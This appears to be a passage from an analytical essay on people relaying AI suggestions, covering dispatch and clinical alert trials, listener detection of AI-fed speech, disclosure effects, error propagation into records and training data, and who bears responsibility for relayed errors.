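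A Swedish trial also found little sign of filtering, even though the software indicated when its advice was less reliable. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases where two or more low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. The software marked the patient at highest risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low. It worked from notes taken during the emergency calls, so it was not making suggestions during a live conversation. Dispatchers then discussed the choice with the nurses who had assessed the patients.

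The trial covered 1,245 such situations. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs taken later, in 68.3% of the 660 situations where dispatchers had the software's advice and 62.5% of the 585 where they did not. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The improvement is borderline, and Spangler and colleagues warn that its statistical significance could change with the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs.

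Dispatchers chose the patient the software marked 81.7% of the time when its confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low. The software's choice was right in 78.5% of high-confidence cases but only 67.4% of low-confidence ones, so dispatchers had good reason to treat the two confidence levels differently, but apparently did not.

The model can also be used to check whether the dispatchers filtered the software's suggestions. They picked the same patient as the software 54.0% of the time without seeing its choice and 80.9% of the time when they saw it. We would expect this increase if they adopted its choice automatically in 58.5% of situations and used their own judgement in the rest. The software alone would have been right 72.2% of the time and the dispatchers alone 62.5%, so this mixture should be right 0.585 × 72.2% + 0.415 × 62.5% = 68.2% of the time. The actual figure was 68.3%. The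 dispatchers improved because the software was more accurate than they were. They did about as well as if they had decided at random when to follow it, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some filtering.

### Why most cardiac arrest alerts were false

Alerts pose a different problem because the situations they warn about are usually rare. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the Copenhagen software that listens to emergency calls. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, before the current generation of language models, but it remains one of the few randomised tests of alerts during live conversation.

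The software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, and raised no alert on 97.4% of other calls. Only 17.8% of its alerts were for actual cardiac arrests, because these made up just 1,110 of the 169,049 calls it processed. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
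| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

The software missed few arrests, but it also raised false alarms on 4,366 (2.6%) of the nearly 168,000 other calls. As a result, only 944 of its 5,310 alerts (17.8%) were correct. If cardiac arrests had been ten times as common, about 70% of its alerts would have been correct. A vendor can therefore report a high accuracy figure for a tool even when most of its alerts are wrong.

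The trial randomly showed or hid the alerts, and its main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its rough 95% confidence interval is −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points, so the alerts could have prevented most of the missed cases or none of them. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, which the alerts could not have achieved because dispatchers missed only 9.5% of these arrests without them.

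The timing is better evidence that the alerts had little influence. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. Under their protocol, dispatchers who heeded an alert were supposed to act at once. If they had done so, the 20-second delay should have been much shorter.

Dispatchers may have been right to doubt any single alert, but acting on all of them would still have been worthwhile if the extra ambulances were available. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would then have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances (a 2.7% increase), or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. The benefit is reduced because not every recognised patient survives, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm could delay help for someone else.

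Alert fatigue, in which frequent false alarms teach people to stop paying attention, only partly explains why dispatchers ignored alerts in the trial. The system displayed about five alerts a day across the whole dispatch centre, and about one of them was true. Dispatchers were probably not overwhelmed by the number of alerts, but they had little reason to find them convincing.

A less sensitive alarm can sometimes do more good. Suppose a stricter version detected only 75% of arrests but gave no alert on 99.5% of other calls. About half of its alerts would be true. If dispatchers acted on 80% of the stricter version's true alerts but only 50% of the original's, they would act on 666 true alerts instead of 472. Those rates of action are invented, and nobody has tested the stricter version. But an employer choosing a threshold needs to know how people respond to the alerts, as well as how many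 arrests the software detects.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a checker for clinicians that Penda Health designed partly to avoid alert fatigue. GPT-4o reviews the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means that it found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged after acknowledging the pop-up.

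Penda had to adjust when the warnings appeared and how serious a problem had to be to trigger one. An early version checked the record only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Another version could start a new check each time a clinician dismissed a red alert, even if the next part of the record was unfinished, causing a string of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda also relaxed the rules on missing patient history, which had required more detail than clinicians could reasonably record.

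In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits still ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians who had the software running but couldn't see its alerts. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach others, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group. This suggests that an employer can raise the correct-use rate without changing the AI model. But comparing clinicians' rates also gives them a reason to write whatever makes the alert go away.

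Clinicians may never have seen some of the alerts they seemed to ignore. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout, after the software produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not display reliably at the time, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it.

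The study covered 39,849 visits. After the adjustment period, independent physicians who reviewed a sample of records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote it. The reviewers did not know which clinicians had the tool, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely, but they often disagreed about whether a record contained an error.

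The colours did carry useful information. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red light for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. Because errors were still common after a green light, a clinician who took green as approval could easily make an omission error.

Clinicians' first drafts also passed the check more often as the study went on. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write records that would pass the check, which would not always change the patient's care.

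*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses. Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, most of these were worth following. The experts rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

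Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They must have ignored some good alerts. Even if they had ignored all 82 that experts did not rate as appropriate, they would still have ignored 150 of the 918 good ones, or 16%. The review provides much less evidence about the pass-through rate, because only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate.

The experts considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed it at least partly in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. Most likely, they often followed one part of a good recommendation and left out another that mattered. For example, a clinician might stop an unnecessary antibiotic but skip the test that the same alert recommended. A pass-through or correct-use rate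 that counts partial use as either full use or no use will hide this problem.

In the earlier study, one clinician complained that the software kept objecting to injections even after the record stated that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians may also have had reasons that they never recorded, which experts who judge a decision from the record can't take into account.

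### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues included 103 clinicians at 16 clinics, and its main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

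The AI Consult group had slightly more treatment failures than the other group, but a lower risk after adjusting for differences in how patients were distributed across clinics. One clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that changes direction after adjustment needs more caution. The best reading is that AI Consult did not greatly reduce treatment failure and may have reduced it a little.

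In a review of 2,000 visits, experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes from clinicians with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher on each. There are several reasons why better notes might not have clearly improved patients' health.

One explanation is that most patients recover anyway. Suppose wrong treatment causes a third of failures, and the tool prevents 13% of wrong treatments, as in the earlier study. If there were 20 failures per 1,000 patients, the tool would prevent about one of them. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000, so it would almost certainly have missed a benefit this small. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

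A note can also improve without any change in care. A clinician may have listened to the patient's chest at every visit but recorded it only after a prompt from AI Consult. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 for those without it. Reviewers who see only the record may rate the longer note higher even if the examinations were the same.

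In the Nigerian study, physicians who read the patients' records reached a different conclusion from those who met the patients. Academic physicians reviewed the care plans for 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the revision as a large change for better or worse. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the plans revised after AI feedback. The on-site physicians found no significant improvement in the same cases.

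The academics were not necessarily wrong. Abaluck and colleagues found that much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more treatment. The academic physicians may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come in for a different problem and was unlikely to take the extra medicine.

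Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of the care they received. In the earlier Kenyan study, patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to visit another clinic.

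Some benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. A patient who starts treatment for high blood pressure may avoid a stroke ten years later, but will probably feel no different at a two-week follow-up call.

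## What happens to an error after it is spoken

Once the agent in the refund call tells the customer she has 45 days, she is the next person who could catch the mistake. If she believes him, the wrong date can enter the shop's records and perhaps the examples used to train the tool. Meanwhile, other agents may be reading the same card to other customers.

### Whether listeners notice borrowed words

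Psychologists studied this question long before language models existed. In 1977 Stanley Milgram, known for his experiments on obedience, had students repeat words that another person spoke into their earpieces. He called a person who repeated words this way a cyranoid, after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which an eloquent man feeds lines to a handsome one. According to *Voices off*, a history of the project, apparently nobody who talked to a cyranoid without being told worked out what was happening. Even when one cyranoid spoke slowly and with an odd rhythm, the strangers she talked to showed no suspicion. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports that Milgram also supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children in interviews with teachers, and that the teachers took the interviews at face value.

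Milgram mostly ran pilot studies and never published his results. Corti and Gillespie therefore repeated his method with proper comparison groups in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method* (2014). According to Jarrett's summary, *No one noticed when this man's speech was fed to him* (2015), forty people each spent ten minutes getting to know a 26-year-old man. With half he spoke for himself, and with the other half he repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman in the next room. Very few people in either group thought he was following a script, and none guessed that he was getting his words by radio.

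In a second study, small panels questioned either a 37-year-old man or a 12-year-old boy about science, history and current affairs. In some sessions the man supplied the boy's answers or the boy supplied the man's. One person in 17 believed that someone else was supplying the answers, and the figure was the same whether or not it was true. When the man spoke the boy's words, the panels blamed him for the poor answers and rated him worse, but they did not make their questions easier. A customer who hears an agent repeat a bad suggestion will probably also conclude that the agent is bad at the job.

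Corti and Gillespie then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. In the most relevant experiment, 41 people expected an ordinary ten-minute chat with a stranger. The replies came from one of three chatbots, and participants either read them on a screen or heard a woman speak them face to face. Of the 21 who read the replies, 14 said afterwards that they had been talking to a computer. Only 3 of the 20 who talked to the woman said so.

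Most of those 20 did notice something odd. Fifteen suspected that the woman was acting or following a script, and some thought the study was about shy people or people with a disability. The 20 also felt less comfortable than the people who read from the screen. These reactions are understandable, because chatbots in 2015 often gave replies that didn't fit the conversation, and the woman took four to six seconds on average to reply. A current model would give her far more sensible replies.

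An echoborg is also an extreme version of a human relay. The woman had to repeat everything, whereas a support agent can drop a silly suggestion or reword a stiff one. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an in-ear assistant that whispers only one to three words at a time. Listeners should find such help even harder to detect, although people in 2026 are much more used to the idea that AI might be involved than Corti and Gillespie's participants were.

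Being more suspicious does not necessarily make people better at detecting AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of voices in phone scams, most listeners took six of eight AI-generated clips for human and five of eight human recordings for AI. They treated pauses and "umm" as signs of a person and very smooth or monotonous speech as signs of a machine. By those standards, an agent who has explained the refund policy many times could sound more artificial than one who stumbles through an AI suggestion. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people who had talked to an AI agent on video said its face, voice and delays gave it away. When a human relays AI suggestions, the face and voice are real, so delay is the only one of these signs left, and a customer may assume that the person is looking something up.

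### Suspicion and actual use have opposite effects

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) asked 219 pairs of strangers to discuss a policy issue by text and randomly decided who would see Google's suggested replies. Participants then guessed how often their partner had used the suggestions. The correlation between these guesses and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in the guesses.

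Participants who suspected their partner of using more AI rated that partner as less cooperative and felt less close to them, but partners' actual AI use improved both ratings. Both results can hold because participants were so bad at guessing how much AI their partner used. Google's suggestions tend to be cheerful, and people liked cheerful partners as long as they did not attribute the cheerfulness to software. The result for suspicion is a correlation, however, and people may suspect AI use in partners they already dislike. The result for actual use is stronger because it relies on random assignment.

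If the same happens in customer service, a customer may like an agent who reads out friendly cards and distrust one who writes his own words but sounds formulaic. Either way, her impression doesn't help her judge whether the refund window is 45 days.

### AI-assisted emotional support

Listeners probably care most about who chose a speaker's words when they are asking for emotional support. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022), Sharma, Lin and colleagues tested a tool called HAILEY with 300 users of TalkLife, a platform where people with mental health problems support each other. Each participant wrote replies to ten existing posts. HAILEY offered to insert new sentences or replace weak ones, for example by changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!"

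Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 for empathy, as scored by a language model from 0 to 6, and replies written without it averaged 1.48, a difference of 19.6%. Other TalkLife users judged the HAILEY replies more empathic in 47% of comparisons and the unaided ones in 37%, with the rest tied. The gain was larger among people who found it hard to write replies (1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without). But participants reported this difficulty only after finishing, so the tool may have influenced who reported it.

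For safety, Sharma and colleagues did not show the replies to the people who had written the posts. The trial therefore shows that HAILEY made replies look more empathic to others, but not whether someone in distress would have felt better understood. The researchers also filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, though one got through because its writer had put spaces between the letters of a word.

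Some participants complained that HAILEY's suggestions wrongly implied they had been through the same problem as the person they were answering. A customer told the wrong refund policy could look it up, but a person who reads "I've been through this too" has almost no way to check it. Only the supporter knows it is false, and a supporter who clicks "insert" without thinking tells a vulnerable person something untrue.

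In October 2022 Koko, another peer-support service, let its volunteers use GPT-3 to draft replies to people who were really seeking help. The volunteers could edit, send or reject each draft. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone and that response times halved. But Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages felt "kind of sterile".

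In January 2023 Morris wrote on Twitter that the approach failed when people found out a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and then told them. Morris replied that the "people" were himself and his team, and that every AI-assisted message had carried a note saying it was written with "Koko Bot". How much recipients understood is unclear. According to Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users*, the note did not explain what Koko Bot was, and Motherboard found that Koko was promising users "real people who truly get you". No ethics board reviewed the test. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Morris said the test was exempt from informed consent rules, while a researcher at the AI Now Institute saw significant ethical concerns.

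Koko does not prove that people reject AI-assisted support once they know about it. If Morris's later account is right, recipients rated the messages highly with the note in plain view. They may not have minded the note, or they may not have noticed or understood it. The evidence consists of a founder's tweets and interviews, which are not enough to settle the matter.

### Whether disclosure helps the listener check

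Controlled experiments mostly find that disclosing AI use lowers trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed it lost trust because their work seemed less legitimate. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025), 261 participants judged the writers of six kinds of text. After learning that AI was involved, they generally found the writers less trustworthy, caring and competent. The drop was largest for personal and social messages, and smaller among participants who knew more about AI.

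The usual explanation is that people read effort as a sign of caring. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and relationships, concludes that they object less to the AI than to the sender handing off the effort. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that recipients learn less about a sender's character from an apology labelled as AI-assisted. Hiding the use of AI can do more harm than disclosing it if the recipient finds out. In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), some people who learned that a partner had used AI came to see the whole earlier exchange as fake.

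A customer who wants to return headphones is unlikely to care how much effort the agent put into a sentence, so disclosing AI help may matter less in customer service. The best evidence for this is *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 1,637 people in total. One player wrote a message to win a second player's trust, in some cases with AI help. The second player then decided how much money to send to the first. The researchers tripled that amount, and the first player chose how much to give back. Disclosing the AI help made no detectable difference to how much money the second player sent. In the second experiment, messages written without AI earned slightly more, whether or not the reader knew who had used it.

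Nearly all of these experiments measure what people think of the sender, which doesn't show whether listeners are better protected from errors. A listener who trusts the agent less is safer only if her trust falls more when he is wrong than when he is right. If it falls equally, she will doubt correct answers too, much as an agent who rejects suggestions at random will reject some correct ones. In one discouraging study that *LLM or Human?* describes, students preferred correct answers from ChatGPT when they did not know the source, but showed a bias towards the human experts once the answers were labelled.

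Listeners may still believe that a speaker's words are her own after a general notice that AI might be supplying them. In another of Corti and Gillespie's experiments, participants knew from the start that the other party was either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Yet 22 of the 28 people who talked to a woman face to face thought she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the words on a screen.

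If a recording told the customer with the headphones that "our agents use AI to help you", she still wouldn't know which sentence came from the AI, and she would have no other source for the refund window. It would help her more if the agent told her where the answer came from and emailed it to her. She could then compare it with her receipt, and if the shop later refused the refund, she would have its promise in writing. These steps would help just as much if the agent had made the mistake himself.

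Simply telling listeners that AI was involved is unlikely to stop many errors, but there are other reasons to disclose it. Purcell and colleagues cite research in which people found hidden AI use unacceptable, and listeners may have a legitimate interest in knowing, whatever the law requires. Disclosure may also soften the reaction to a failure. *Trust me, I'm a bot*, a study of customer-service chatbots, found that when a chatbot failed, customers were more likely to stay with the company if they knew it was a chatbot, though disclosure reduced trust in high-stakes services.

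### How an error gets into the records

After the conversation ends, a wrong answer can remain in the call summary, the customer's file and the data used to improve the model. Parts of this process are well documented, and others are only plausible.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents' chats become training data for the tool | Documented at the software company |
| Agents' reactions to suggestions are used to retrain the tool | Documented at Airbnb |
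| Poor notes lead to worse AI advice | Documented in the Nigerian clinics |
| A wrong suggestion that an agent accepts in haste counts as a good one | Inferred from how such data work |
| A wrong answer enters a summary or file and misleads the next agent | Inferred |
| Retraining makes the tool repeat the wrong answer | Inferred |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the software company's vendor labelled its training chats with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The vendor also used top agents' chats for further training. A wrong answer that sounds right, like the one in the refund call, can score well on both labels. If an agent reads out many cards with such answers, his figures improve, and the vendor may give his chats extra weight in training.

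Some systems also learn from whether agents accept a suggestion. How useful this is depends on how well agents tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In the shop whose agents used 20 of 100 wrong suggestions and 720 of 900 right ones, only 2.7% of the suggestions used were wrong, compared with 10% of all suggestions, so the agents' choices would make fairly clean training data. If they had used 80 of the wrong ones, 10% of the accepted suggestions would have been wrong, the same share as among all suggestions. The vendor could then learn nothing from the agents' choices about which suggestions were right.

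The health workers in Nigeria were close to that point. Of the recommendations that would have moved a care plan towards or away from the physician's, about 40% were harmful by that standard. Of those the health workers followed, about 38% were harmful. A vendor that treated their acceptances as approval would be training its model on almost the same mixture of good and bad advice that the model had produced.

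Rejections can also mislead. The shop's agents rejected 80 wrong suggestions and 180 right ones, so 69% of the rejected suggestions were right. A vendor that marked every rejected suggestion as bad would mostly penalise correct answers. Wrong suggestions were still overrepresented among the rejections, so a careful vendor could learn something from them.

Vendors can limit the damage. Airbnb's agents could look things up before choosing between drafts, so their choices are probably more reliable than a click made during a phone call. The software company's vendor also trained its model to favour replies that included suitable technical documents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the tool over their study period, but they measured its effect on productivity, which could hold steady while particular wrong answers became more common.

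An error can also spread more simply, through the customer's file. Suppose software summarises the refund call as "Customer told she can return the headphones within 45 days." This accurately records what the agent told her. Three days later, she calls again to ask for a shipping label. A second agent reads the note and confirms the 45 days, and if the tool also reads the file, it may suggest the same figure. The customer has now heard the same answer from two people, and the second agent may have seen it in two places, but it all comes from one old help article.

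This example is invented, but there is some evidence for one step in it. The model in the Nigerian study gave better advice about tests when it had better notes, so a false statement in a customer's file could make advice worse. The file may also not show where the statement came from. Unless the employer keeps the card with the transcript, anyone who investigates later will find only that an agent gave a wrong answer, and may send the agent for retraining while the card stays in use.

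Correcting the article may not stop the error. A tool that looks up the article each time will give the right answer once the article is corrected. But a model that has learned "45 days" from thousands of past chats may keep producing it. The error may also remain in the store of ready-made answers and the notes in customers' files, and agents who learned the rule from the card may keep repeating it.

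### When thousands of speakers share one adviser

Without a shared tool, one agent may misremember the refund window while another gets it right. With the tool, both see the same card, so if the card is wrong, both may repeat the error. This can make very bad days much more likely even if the average number of errors stays the same.

Suppose n conversations take place in a day and each has a probability p of containing a wrong answer. On average, np conversations go wrong. A single conversation, counted as 1 if it goes wrong and 0 if it does not, has a variance of p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two conversations is c, each pair has a covariance of cp(1 − p). There are n(n − 1) such pairs when we count each in both orders, as the variance of a sum requires. Adding everything up gives the variance of the number of wrong conversations:

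np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)c]

With 1,000 conversations a day and a 2% error rate, an average of 20 conversations a day contain an error, whatever the correlation between errors. The standard deviation of that daily count changes a lot with the correlation.

| Correlation between conversations (c) | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 14.7 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 |

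If errors are independent, nearly every day has between about 10 and 30 errors. With a correlation of 0.1, there could instead be no errors on five days out of six and errors in 120 conversations on the sixth, perhaps because a policy changed that morning. An employer that looked at one of the five good days would think the tool made no errors.

When errors are correlated, the share of wrong conversations remains variable even in a large call centre. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of that share stays at about 4.4 percentage points however many conversations there are. If errors were independent, it would shrink as the number of conversations grew, to only 0.04 points at 100,000 conversations.

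We don't know what c is for any real tool. It would differ between topics, since an outdated article about refunds would affect every refund question but no password resets. It is also above zero without AI, because agents attend the same training and read the same memos, so what matters is how much a tool adds. Speakers who reject suggestions for their own reasons would lower the correlation, while newcomers who all learned the job from the tool would tend to miss the same errors, which would raise it.

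Some evidence indicates that suggestions make speakers more alike. At the software company, the wording of low-skilled and high-skilled agents became more similar when they used the tool, while the similarity did not change among agents without it. But similar wording is only indirect evidence of shared mistakes. Two agents can use the same greeting and give different refund dates, and low-skilled agents who copy good habits from better colleagues may make fewer errors.

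In their second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues gave 291 pairs of people positive suggestions, negative suggestions, Google's usual suggestions or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers left the suggested messages out of the analysis, so it came mostly from people sending the suggestions they were given. A vendor that adjusts its model's tone, or how readily it offers refunds, could likewise change thousands of conversations overnight without any agent deciding to behave differently.

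The best reply to this worry is that a shared mistake is easier to find and correct. If 120 customers hear the same wrong refund window, their complaints will look alike, and someone can trace them to one article and correct the answer for every agent with a single edit. If 120 agents each misremembered a different rule, a manager would have to find and correct each mistake separately. The employer can also search its logs for everyone who heard the wrong answer, which is hard when the error was only in one agent's memory.

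Editing the article protects later callers, but only after somebody notices the error. One way people discover mistakes is by hearing different answers from two agents, such as 30 days and 45 days for a refund. If both agents wrongly say 45, the customer will take it as confirmed. Complaints about refunds also arrive late. If 20 customers a day hear the wrong deadline and the first refused refund comes to light after two weeks, 280 people have already heard it. They will go on believing they have 45 days unless the shop contacts them.

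## Whether the speaker can fairly be held responsible

When the shop refuses the first refund and the customer complains, a manager who listens to the recording may well conclude that the agent is responsible. Whether that is fair depends on what the agent could control and know at the time.

### The argument against the speaker

The case for blaming the speaker has three premises:

- Control: the speaker could have said something else.
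- Knowledge: the speaker could have known that the suggestion was wrong.
- Choice: the speaker decided to say it, and nobody forced the decision.

If all three are true, the speaker deserves blame, much like someone who spreads a rumour they could easily have checked. Blame is separate from the duty to put things right. An agent who made an innocent mistake should still call the customer back once he learns of it, and the shop may owe her a refund even if nobody acted badly.

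The premises fit a physician who reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient. She can rewrite or delete the draft, she has the patient's record and years of training, and nobody is waiting on the line. If she sends a reply that leaves out an urgent warning, much of the blame is hers. But most physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed most of the flawed drafts. If nearly all her colleagues would have missed the same error, she "could have known" only in the sense that the information was in front of her. Carelessness isn't excused by being common, but a clinic that knows about these results can't treat her approval as proof that somebody checked the draft.

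In the refund call, the agent had control, because he could have said "let me check that". He had partial knowledge, since he vaguely remembered an email. The colleague who joined after that email went out had no reason to doubt the card, so the knowledge premise is false for her and she deserves almost no blame. Whether either of them had a choice depends on what happens to agents who stop to check.

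A dispatcher is more likely to make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct alert. He could have acted on it, but fewer than one in five of the Copenhagen alerts were right and he had seconds to decide whether this one was, so it was reasonable to doubt it. The people who chose the alarm's threshold and wrote the protocol were better placed to judge when dispatchers should act, because they had figures for thousands of calls. The dispatcher would deserve more blame if the caller had also described clear signs of cardiac arrest.

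### How working conditions weaken the premises

Time pressure reduces both control and knowledge, because the agent has no time to look something up or to find out that he should. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are rushed, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Gitau is writing about pathologists, but a busy agent reading a card from his own employer faces the same conditions. A card without a source or date increases the danger because it looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

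A target for short calls can leave an agent with time to check any one suggestion but not all of them. Suppose she takes 60 calls a day, each with one suggestion she can't verify from memory. Checking takes 45 seconds, and her target leaves 30 spare seconds per call, or 1,800 seconds a day, which is enough for 40 checks. If she can't tell which suggestions are risky, she will miss about a third of the wrong ones even if every check works. A manager who reviews one bad call will see that she had time to check that suggestion and may not consider the other 59.

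Penalties for departing from the script weaken the argument that speakers are responsible because they choose what to say. An agent who loses part of his bonus whenever he rewords a suggestion still has a choice, but his employer has made it expensive to choose carefully. The speaker doesn't set the targets and penalties or design the card, so the people who do bear some of the responsibility for the resulting errors.

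### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people often blame the human closest to a failure even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a key tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming it primarily on "human error".

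Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. They had enough height to recover, but the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became too extreme for the computer to accept, and it started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle.

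Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that control had spread to designers, managers and software while "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when newspapers blamed the computer after a software error made a radiation machine called the Therac-25 give patients massive overdoses. The technicians had almost no way to know that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. A person relaying an AI's words is in a less favourable position than those technicians, because the listener has heard only one voice and can complain the same day.

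Elish interprets a few famous accidents and does not measure how often operators get blame they don't deserve. We also can't use her concept to decide how much blame would be fair, because we have to establish what the operator could control and know before we can call the blame misplaced.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a related objection to rules that require a human to review an algorithm's output. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the rules make a flawed tool look safe and shift accountability from the leaders and vendors behind it to frontline staff. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but blamed "sloppy, sloppy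 investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

An employer could treat its agents the same way, by crediting the tool when it is right and blaming them when it is wrong. Green reports that Austria's employment service did something similar when it promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but defended it as only a "second opinion".

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. But a refund window is easy to check if the card shows the rule and its date, so the critique is stronger for alerts than for factual answers with a good source.

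Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. A shop doesn't need public approval, but it could reasonably be required to show that its agents catch wrong suggestions before it counts the agents as a safeguard.

### Why speakers should keep some responsibility

Professionals answer for the advice they adopt. A physician who follows a colleague's bad suggestion is still to blame, because a physician's job is to exercise judgement and carries the authority to reject advice. It is hard to see why this should change when the suggestion comes from software. The argument is weaker for the agent, whose job is to state the shop's rules. Few people would blame him for reading a wrong price from the shop's own price list, and the card is closer to a price list than to a colleague's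 opinion. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent who knows that the cards are sometimes wrong has more reason to be careful.

Removing responsibility could also make speakers less careful. The Alibaba workers who seemed to make less effort after late takeovers earned no quality bonus on those chats. Penda's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved once they knew how they compared with their peers. Neither case shows the effect of responsibility alone, because other things differed too.

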